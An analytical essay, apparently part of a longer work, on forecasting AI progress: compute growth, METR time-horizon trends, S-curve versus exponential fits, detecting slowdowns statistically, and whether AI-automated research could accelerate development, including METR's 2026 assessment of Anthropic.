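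Spending has so far sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Revenue pays for part of this. You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that Anthropic's had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

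Money becomes a limit later, because OpenAI and Anthropic can first outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. Together they probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's compute triples. Their share doubles within 2.5 years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. For the companies to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. It still expects progress to continue, because even constant spending adds more and better chips every year.

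### Chip sales slowed and capability did not

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In log units, growth fell from 1.8 to 0.9 a year, about the same halving as in the worked example. If chip sales were a good measure of developers' compute, the model would predict that the doubling time of the horizon roughly doubled after 2023.

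It shortened instead, according to METR's estimates since 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on the ECI became 90 per cent faster in April 2024 and that growth in METR's horizon became 40 per cent faster that October. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score rose by 12 points between December 2024 and December 2025. It had risen by about 19 more by November 2026, though scores move a little as Epoch AI updates the index. Of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 study, only WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no tools, did not speed up, and progress on it continued in a straight line.

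Chip sales are a poor test of the model, though. Sales cover only new chips, while a developer can also use every chip it already has. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The sales figure also includes chips for cloud customers, recommendation systems and running finished models. Frontier developers probably had less than half of the total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. New chips take up to two quarters to go into service, and an AI model trained on them comes out later still.

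The comparison with 2023 also exaggerates the slowdown, because that year included the rush for H100 chips after ChatGPT's release. Any further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The growth rate also depends on the unit used to measure computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

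So it is unsurprising that capability did not slow when chip sales did. But the model cannot easily explain why horizon growth sped up, because OpenAI's compute grew at about the same rate in 2024 and 2025, which should have kept horizon growth steady.

### Testing the premises

One possible explanation is that developers changed how they divide their compute. The model assumes a fixed split, and Whitfill and colleagues work out the error if the split moves. The bracket in the growth equation gains an extra term:

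(s_E − (λ/β) × s_C) × [g(C) − g(E)]

where s_E and s_C are the shares of compute that go to experiments and training. They take training to be about a tenth of the total and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Suppose a developer raised training's share from a tenth to a half. Training compute would rise fivefold and experimental compute would fall by 44 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.454, the horizon would end up about 1.6 times as long, which is five months of progress at the old rate. A change of split can therefore bend the trend for a while but cannot carry it for years.

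Training compute may not have been growing much. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years, but still called compute perhaps the most important resource for research. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26.

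If a developer's training compute stayed constant while its experimental compute quadrupled every year, the model would predict horizon growth of 0.454 × 0.95 × 1.39 = 0.6 log units a year, or a doubling every 14 months. Recent horizons have doubled several times faster than that. Either algorithms respond much more strongly to experiments than the model assumes, or something besides compute is improving them. Outsiders may soon be able to check the split between training and experimental compute more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measurements of the company, including its compute allocation.

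Constant elasticity is another weak point. Whitfill and colleagues derive it from two straight lines, which could also arise if a third input, such as research staff, had grown steadily at the same time. It is also doubtful that algorithms can be cleanly separated from compute. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM design that grows with scale. Where that happens, a better algorithm also raises the return on compute.

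Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. ITHome reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on Anthropic's version of the ECI (137 against 149). A forecaster can count the gains from reinforcement learning as better algorithms, but a slope estimated from pretraining runs does not show how long those gains will last.

Whitfill and colleagues examined the premise that only compute limits research by adding labour, L, to the ideas equation:

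dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

With α at about 0.67, labour has twice the weight of experimental compute. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, if staff kept growing at that pace, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute, so they add little to horizon growth despite their weight. If staff growth slowed along with compute growth, as it might if both depend on the same investors, the cut would be close to 50 per cent.

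That conclusion would change if AI systems did a large part of the research. With the same parameters, if compute growth fell from 1.2 to 0.6 log units a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old path. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a reason to doubt such fast growth. It estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of the labour and experiments still need compute.

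Other evidence suggests a larger effect. METR estimates that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Usage measures useful labour only loosely, but nothing else in the model grows nearly as fast.

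## Forecasting with curves that level off

In the input model, capability grows for as long as someone keeps adding compute. A more pessimistic view is that each driver's contribution follows an S-curve. It rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, after which adding more of the driver brings almost nothing. On this view, the capability trend has looked exponential only because a new driver has always arrived before the last one leveled off. Ayres's envelope curves start from the same assumption, so S-curves alone do not imply a slowdown, and the forecast depends on whether another driver arrives in time.

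### How S-curves add up to a straight line

The standard S-curve is the logistic or sigmoid curve, which solves

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows exponentially. Yearly gains are largest at the inflection point, where y is half of L, and shrink after that. The growth rate in log units, k × (1 − y/L), falls from the start and is half its initial value at the inflection point.

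Suppose each driver's contribution to the logarithm of capability follows such a curve. Each driver eventually adds 2.4 log units (an 11-fold gain) and takes 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of those units. If a new driver reaches its midpoint every two years, capability grows by an average of 1.2 log units a year, the long-run rate of METR's time horizon. The growth rate varies only between 1.03 and 1.37, and ordinary scatter in a plot would hide that variation. The table compares this with a case in which no new driver follows the latest one.

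| Time from the latest driver's midpoint | Growth if successors arrive | Growth if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year before | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| At the midpoint | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| 1 year after | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| 2 years after | 1.37 | 0.09 |

The two cases are almost identical a year before the midpoint. Growth then halves within a year of the midpoint and nearly stops within two.

### Base models times reasoning

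Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied this idea to METR's data. They think that developers improved base models exponentially until about 2023 by scaling up data and model size, and then ran into the cost of scaling further. Training models to reason, which began in earnest with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, kept the total rising. Their equation for the time horizon h is

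h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

The base capability b and the reasoning capability r are both sigmoid functions of a model's release date that rise from 0 to 1, except that r is set to 0 for models without reasoning training. The constant γ₁ sets the scale, and γ₂ sets how much reasoning can multiply the horizon. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong one much better.

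They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k sigmoids:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart, with α at least 2. Each factor grows at a rate of about 1 until its inflection point and then stops growing, so the growth rate of the product is roughly the number of factors whose inflection points are still ahead. With four factors it starts at 4 and drops to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The theorem states this in three parts:

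- Before the first inflection point, f grows like e^(kx).
- Between the first and the last, f is roughly exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²). The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero.
- After the last, f stays between a quarter and 1, so growth is over.

The theorem assumes that all k technologies are present from the start, so it describes growth that keeps slowing down. The logarithm of a sigmoid always bends downwards, as does a sum of such logarithms, which means the growth rate of a product of sigmoids can never rise. METR's and Epoch AI's data, however, show progress speeding up in 2024. The equation that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can produce this speed-up because its factor 1 + γ₂ × r stays at 1 until reasoning models appear and then starts to rise. The theorem describes how a wave of progress ends but explains little about how it began.

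### The fit to 15 frontier models

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In their two-part model, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They also fitted a single sigmoid directly to the time horizons. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, before the newest of these models was released.

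To compare curves, they calculated the mean squared difference between the fitted and the measured horizons. The horizons in the data were at most a few hours, so the errors must be in minutes. Taking square roots gives the typical miss:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
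| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These numbers are weak evidence for levelling off because the curves were fitted in different ways. METR's curve was fitted by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, the single sigmoid by minimising errors in minutes, and the two-part models by maximising the likelihood of success or failure on each task. These differences greatly affect the errors in the table. The model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could not fit worse than METR's curve if both were fitted the same way, but its error is eight times as large. The two-sigmoid model should likewise fit at least as well as the single sigmoid, but its error is more than seven times as large.

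Squared errors in minutes also give almost all the weight to the latest models. A 20 per cent miss on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds about 750 to the sum, while a 20 per cent miss on GPT-4's 4 minutes adds 0.64. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would add only 16 to the single sigmoid's total of about 410. That is why a curve whose growth rate can only fall gets the best score on data in which growth sped up. It has to match the steep, nearly straight climb of the last year or so, but missing the earlier models adds little to its total.

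Ge and colleagues measured all of these errors in-sample, on the same 15 AI models they had used for fitting. A curve with more free parameters nearly always has a lower in-sample error, whether or not it predicts anything. METR's exponential has two parameters, the single sigmoid has three, and the two-part model has six plus a separate slope for every AI model.

The two dates in the two-part model are also poorly supported. At most seven of the 15 models use reasoning, all released within 14 months, and the date for reasoning is more than six months after the last of these came out. The last model on the list that certainly lacked long reasoning came out in October 2024, a month before the estimated inflection of base capability. After that, the data reflect little except the product of the two parts, and many different pairs of curves have the same product.

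Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this, listing in-sample evaluation, the mismatched loss functions and the untested assumption of multiplication as limitations. They call continued exponential growth plausible, and describe their aim as "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth" rather than to make a rigorous forecast. But their conclusion is bolder, describing the increase as plateauing or possibly linear. The title of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is also bolder: *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

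### The projected ceiling and the models of 2026

Ge and colleagues show their ceilings only in charts, but they report enough numbers to work out an upper limit for the single sigmoid's ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve is 6 June 2025, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value on that date. The curve was lower then than on 7 August, when GPT-5 came out. If it passed through GPT-5's 137 minutes, the ceiling is below 4 hours 34 minutes. The curve may have missed GPT-5, but the reported error limits the miss for any one model to about 20 minutes, which raises the upper limit to 5 hours 14 minutes.

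Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data. *How to game the METR plot* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is too wide to rule out the ceiling. Eleven days after the preprint's date of 9 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That estimate is also fragile, but METR found that it falls to 9 hours if the easiest tasks are treated differently and to 7 hours 11 minutes if the publicly available tasks are left out, both still above the ceiling. By November the best models were at about 40 hours, roughly eight times the ceiling.

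Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* plots the next model released after the analysis far above the projected curve. The post accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but disputes the assumption that this happens just as the forecast is made. It compares the forecast to United Nations projections that repeatedly showed countries' falling birth rates about to level off.

The two-part model takes a little longer to fail. In June 2026 the reasoning term would be at half its maximum and the base term above half, so the horizon could grow less than fourfold from there. METR measured a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023, and at that pace fourfold growth takes until late February 2027. Even if the model's June level were correct, the horizon would exceed the model's maximum before then unless growth slows.

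### What early data show about a ceiling

METR had rejected S-curves for its own forecasts because the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data give very different ceilings. When the horizon y is 5 per cent of its ceiling L, the growth rate is only 5 per cent below k, for example 1.14 instead of 1.2 log units a year. The total shortfall against a pure exponential is −ln(1 − y/L) log units, which is 0.1 at a tenth of the ceiling and 0.69 at the inflection point. If individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 log units, a model exactly on the logistic curve is two standard deviations below the exponential only when the horizon reaches 55 per cent of its ceiling.

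*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data can fail to reveal an S-curve's ceiling even without noise. In one family of S-curves, growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slows. Curves from this family with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 follow the same path until each reaches half its own ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect early measurements could not distinguish them. A forecaster who fits an ordinary logistic curve to such data will still get a definite ceiling, but it comes from the choice of formula.

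They also found that a sigmoid fitted before the true inflection point tends to place the inflection close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. The single sigmoid of Ge and colleagues matches this pattern well, with an inflection point five months before its last data point. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows abruptly. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports a similar bias towards low ceilings. It describes how Debecker and Modis made 35,000 fits to simulated S-curves with random noise to estimate the uncertainty of the results, and it advises trying several fits that weight the data points differently.

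Epidemics provide a test because the final number of cases eventually becomes known. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a chain of S-curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which came in two waves. New infections in the second wave peaked on 24 May. Using data to 25 May, the estimated final size of that wave was 223 cases (interval 200 to 247). Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the first interval. It took seven days to recognise the turning point. The curve fitted to the first wave also contained no information about the second, much as a curve fitted to base models contains none about reasoning.

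Information from outside the time series can improve these forecasts. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Brazil's Zika outbreaks, found that estimates of the final size converge only once the data go slightly past the turning point. Setting the turning point in advance, based on the season when mosquitoes die off, made the estimates much better. For AI, the nearest equivalents are limits on inputs, such as chip production or the share of compute that a new training method can still absorb. Nobody has an independent estimate of the longest horizon that reasoning training can produce.

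*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested this on METR's task results up to GPT-5.2, in December 2025. It fitted four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which means the horizon grows exponentially), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. All four predicted task outcomes about equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067 in the predicted probabilities. Adding METR's older data back to 2019 did not separate them either. Their forecasts still differ greatly, because the first three eventually reach a one-month horizon and the saturating curve almost never does. As the post acknowledges, the choice between them therefore came from the forecaster's prior beliefs.

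### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to earlier data and test their predictions on later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2. For the time horizon, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict the time horizons of later models. It then repeated the process, adding one model at a time to the fitting data, until the data ran out. It ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off.

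The eight candidates were a single straight line, a line with at most one break, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upwards, the steepest of which reaches infinity at a finite date. The pair of lines did best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI tested the ranking by dropping single data points or short stretches of data and checking whether the winner changed. Several of the upward-bending curves did about as well on each measure, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

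On WeirdML, a single line fit best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at the benchmark's unusual rules, but also notes that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The measures on which progress sped up all focus on programming and mathematics, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

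This comparison is a limited test of levelling off because none of the eight candidates is an S-curve, and only the broken line and the pair of lines could have shown a slowdown. It shows that progress sped up after 2023, which is compatible with reasoning being on the steep part of an S-curve. The winning candidate also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models after seeing that they mattered. In mid-2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

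### How long a slowdown takes to show

Suppose capability growth halves from 1.2 to 0.6 log units a year, so that the gap between the old trend line and the new one widens by 0.6 log units a year. Suppose also that individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts about two thirds of them within a factor of 1.5 of it. That much scatter is realistic, because the factor-of-two uncertainty that METR attributes to the choice of tasks corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35 if it is a 95 per cent range, and models also differ in quality.

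A new model is two standard deviations below the old line when the gap reaches 0.8, so the delay is

2 × 0.4 / (1.2 − 0.6) = 1.33 years, or 16 months

Even then, the chance of seeing such a low reading is only about 50 per cent, because the model's own scatter is as likely to raise the reading as to lower it. To have an 80 per cent chance of seeing one, the forecaster has to wait 23 months.

Several models shorten the wait. A model released t years after the break is expected to be 0.6 × t below the old line, so later models carry more information and should get more weight. With the best weights, the combined shortfall, measured in standard deviations, is

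(0.6 / 0.4) × √(sum of t² over all models since the break)

It reaches two when the sum of t², with t in years, reaches 1.78. Four models released 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after the break are just enough, since they give 0.06 + 0.25 + 0.56 + 1 = 1.87.

| Frontier models since the break | Wait for two standard deviations | Wait for three |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 months | 24 months |
| One every three months | 12 months | 18 months |
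| One every month | 9 months | 12 months |

The gain is modest because the early models after a break are still close to the old line, however many there are. The three-standard-deviation column is more realistic because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old line and the date of the break, and a forecaster who has to try many possible dates will find some apparent break by chance. Break dates are uncertain even in hindsight. Epoch AI's estimates of when progress sped up in 2024 differ by six months between the ECI and the time horizon, and the earlier estimate is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

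The same formula shows that the 15 models could have provided little evidence of a slowdown in June 2025. Only Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came after the single sigmoid's inflection point, by one, two and five and a half months respectively. Their combined shortfall would have been about 0.7 standard deviations if growth had halved at the inflection point, and 1.5 if it had stopped.

A slowdown can be detected earlier in a measure with less scatter. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the next ECI record was 9.6 points wide in November 2026, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the ECI trend slowed from 14 points a year to 7, a single record would be two standard deviations below the old trend line after about 10 months.

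A switch that brings a sudden jump is easier to notice. A one-off gain of 0.8 log units, a factor of 2.2, shows up in the first model that has it. Learning whether the slope has also changed takes much longer, because that again depends on a gap that widens slowly. Epoch AI's comparison came 19 months after the first reasoning model and still did not settle the new growth rate.

Measurement errors that grow with the horizon can hide a slowdown. The longest tasks in METR's suite probably take less time than listed, because the highest values in a noisy set of estimates tend to be overestimates. This inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction METR tried cut those horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60 per cent. If a 30 per cent bias built up just as the growth rate halved, it would hide the first seven months of the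 slowdown.

The limits of the task suite can also create a false plateau. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a forecaster enters METR's "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours for each new model, the trend will appear to flatten, and an S-curve will fit it very well.

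## Forecasting when AI speeds up its own development

Forecasters who expect every driver to level off commonly suggest research done by AI systems as the next one. Unlike larger training runs or reinforcement learning, this driver grows with the capability it produces, so the trend accelerates if the feedback is strong enough.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff handed over more of their coding to AI. Until 2023 they wrote their own code. They then pasted in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it can do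 most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The estimate comes from a prototype index that Anthropic built from its own Slack messages and documents, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

### The feedback condition

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, study whether such a loop could sustain itself without extra chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Whether one happens depends on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

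Suppose AI systems do all the research and the developer's stock of chips is fixed. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency also needs more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

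If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, the loop still adds to progress, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 44 months | 148 months |
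| 1 | the same time | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 23 months | 35 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 20 months | 26 months |

The first few doublings take broadly similar times in each case, and the differences become clear only later. Early on, a forecaster would find it hard to tell an r of 0.8 from one of 1.25. When r is above 1, the formula also gives infinite efficiency after a finite time (29 months when r is 1.5). No real system can reach infinite efficiency, so the formula must fail before then.

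In the ideas equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, r corresponds to λ/β, for which they took an estimate of 0.95. That is just below the threshold, but nobody knows the ratio to within 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that every efficiency gain is used to run more copies of the same AI researcher. A developer can instead use the gain to train a more capable researcher with the same compute, which could make the feedback loop stronger.

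### How scarce compute weakens the loop

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so doubling the number of AI researchers does not double the number of experiments the chips can run. If experimental compute is fixed and the labour exponent is 0.67, the value Whitfill and colleagues used, the 0.95 falls to about 0.64 and the feedback loop fades.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles, fixed compute and the time needed to train each new generation of AI, which could be months. Forethought thinks developers may get around both. Better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more experiments and finish each training run sooner. If efficiency gains carried over fully to experiments, the 0.64 would return to 0.95. However, a developer that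 uses a twofold efficiency gain to halve its training time cannot also use that gain to make the model better.

A constant exponent may also be too generous to labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula from economics known as constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on labour L and compute C, both measured relative to today, it is

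pace of progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes a product of powers, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is negative, the L term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵ = 32, which matches Forethought's statement that unlimited superintelligent labour would raise the pace about 30-fold.

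| Research labour, with compute fixed | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times today's | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 2 |

Epoch AI has argued that if the two inputs are complements in this sense, a shortage of compute will end any acceleration that comes from software alone. That is right about the long run, but whether ρ is 0 or −0.2 matters much less over the next few years, because the two columns are nearly the same until labour has grown about tenfold. A value near −1 would make a noticeable difference soon, because labour alone could then never more than double the pace.

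Compute also has its own feedback loop, because more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build, but forecasters still cannot treat compute as wholly independent of capability.

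### The AI Futures Model

To turn the loop into dates, a forecaster needs a rule for how capability becomes research labour. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), an update from the AI Futures Project, bases its rule on METR's time horizon. The project built a model partly because experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, academics' median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Prediction markets' median was 2030, and the boldest forecasts from Anthropic and OpenAI were for 2027 and 2028.

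As effective compute grows in the model, AI's time horizon lengthens, until AI can do all of a developer's coding. AI then takes over research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Automated research raises algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that, in the first stage, each doubling of the time horizon may need less extra effective compute than the last. The argument is that an AI able to do a one-year project may already have most of the skills it would need for a two-year one. METR notes that the results are highly sensitive to how fast later doublings become easier. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the horizon starts at 40 hours, about where the best models stood in November 2026, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute keeps growing at a constant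 rate.

| Each doubling takes | Time until a horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours) | Time until 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| the same time as the last | 23 months | 49 months |
| 10 per cent less | 18 months | 29 months |
| 20 per cent less | 14 months | 19 months |

With a 20 per cent reduction, the horizon becomes infinite after 20 months, and with a 10 per cent reduction, after 40. We can't determine which row is right from any measurement of current models. The shorter doubling times that METR has measured for recent models might mean that doublings are getting easier. They might equally be due to the arrival of reinforcement learning, in which case the doubling time should stop shrinking once the use of reinforcement learning stops growing unusually fast.

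The December model put full automation of coding about three years later than the project's previous model, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, then simplified the model to eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, the simpler version predicts 99 per cent automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Both forecasts came out before any outsider had measured the speed-up inside a frontier developer.

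### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made that measurement while working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its report on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes much of the report (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures, records of algorithmic gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, headcount, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information as too sensitive.

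The main finding was that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's internal index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years' progress, at the old rate, in one year. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3.

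This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. From public models alone, one could argue that scores had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise grown at the old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also had data on three internal models, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models. The result also depends on when the faster growth is assumed to start. In April, when Mythos Preview was the newest model in the data, Anthropic estimated that growth had risen 1.9-fold if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it came one model later.

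Infobae reports that METR raised two further doubts about its own estimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also said the estimate might be too low, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Its estimate that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the speed-up applies to October 2026. AI's contribution had grown over time, and METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Most of the help came from AI assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

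Staff surveys gave much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

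METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. The finding is best read as the absence of an obvious obstacle for one year. A year of data is not enough to tell whether ρ is negative enough to matter once AI labour has grown a hundredfold.

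Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. It redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed list of the data METR had seen. METR could still publish its conclusions and state which findings depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

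METR has some standing to disagree with Anthropic on this subject. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because its argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had not set out to find a large speed-up. thezvi notes that the team had not expected one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3-fold for the year.

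The finding weakens the main reason for the AI Futures Project's later dates. Research at one company had roughly doubled in speed well before AI could do all the coding, and thezvi puts this several months ahead of AI 2027, the project's earlier scenario.

### Labour or compute

METR's statement about training compute leaves open whether other research compute helped cause the speed-up. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that before the final training run, companies use compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Anthropic could have kept its training runs modest while greatly increasing this research compute. Tadepalli, writing on 28 November 2026, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up because research compute also grew.

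A simple production function shows what the disagreement turns on:

research output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour includes work done by AI. The exponents come from Kwa's guess, in a July 2026 note for METR, that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would double the speed of research overall. That implies a labour exponent of ln 2 / ln 3.5 = 0.55 and, if doubling both inputs doubles output, a compute exponent of 0.45. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa argued that coding agents alone had therefore probably more than doubled what each researcher could do.

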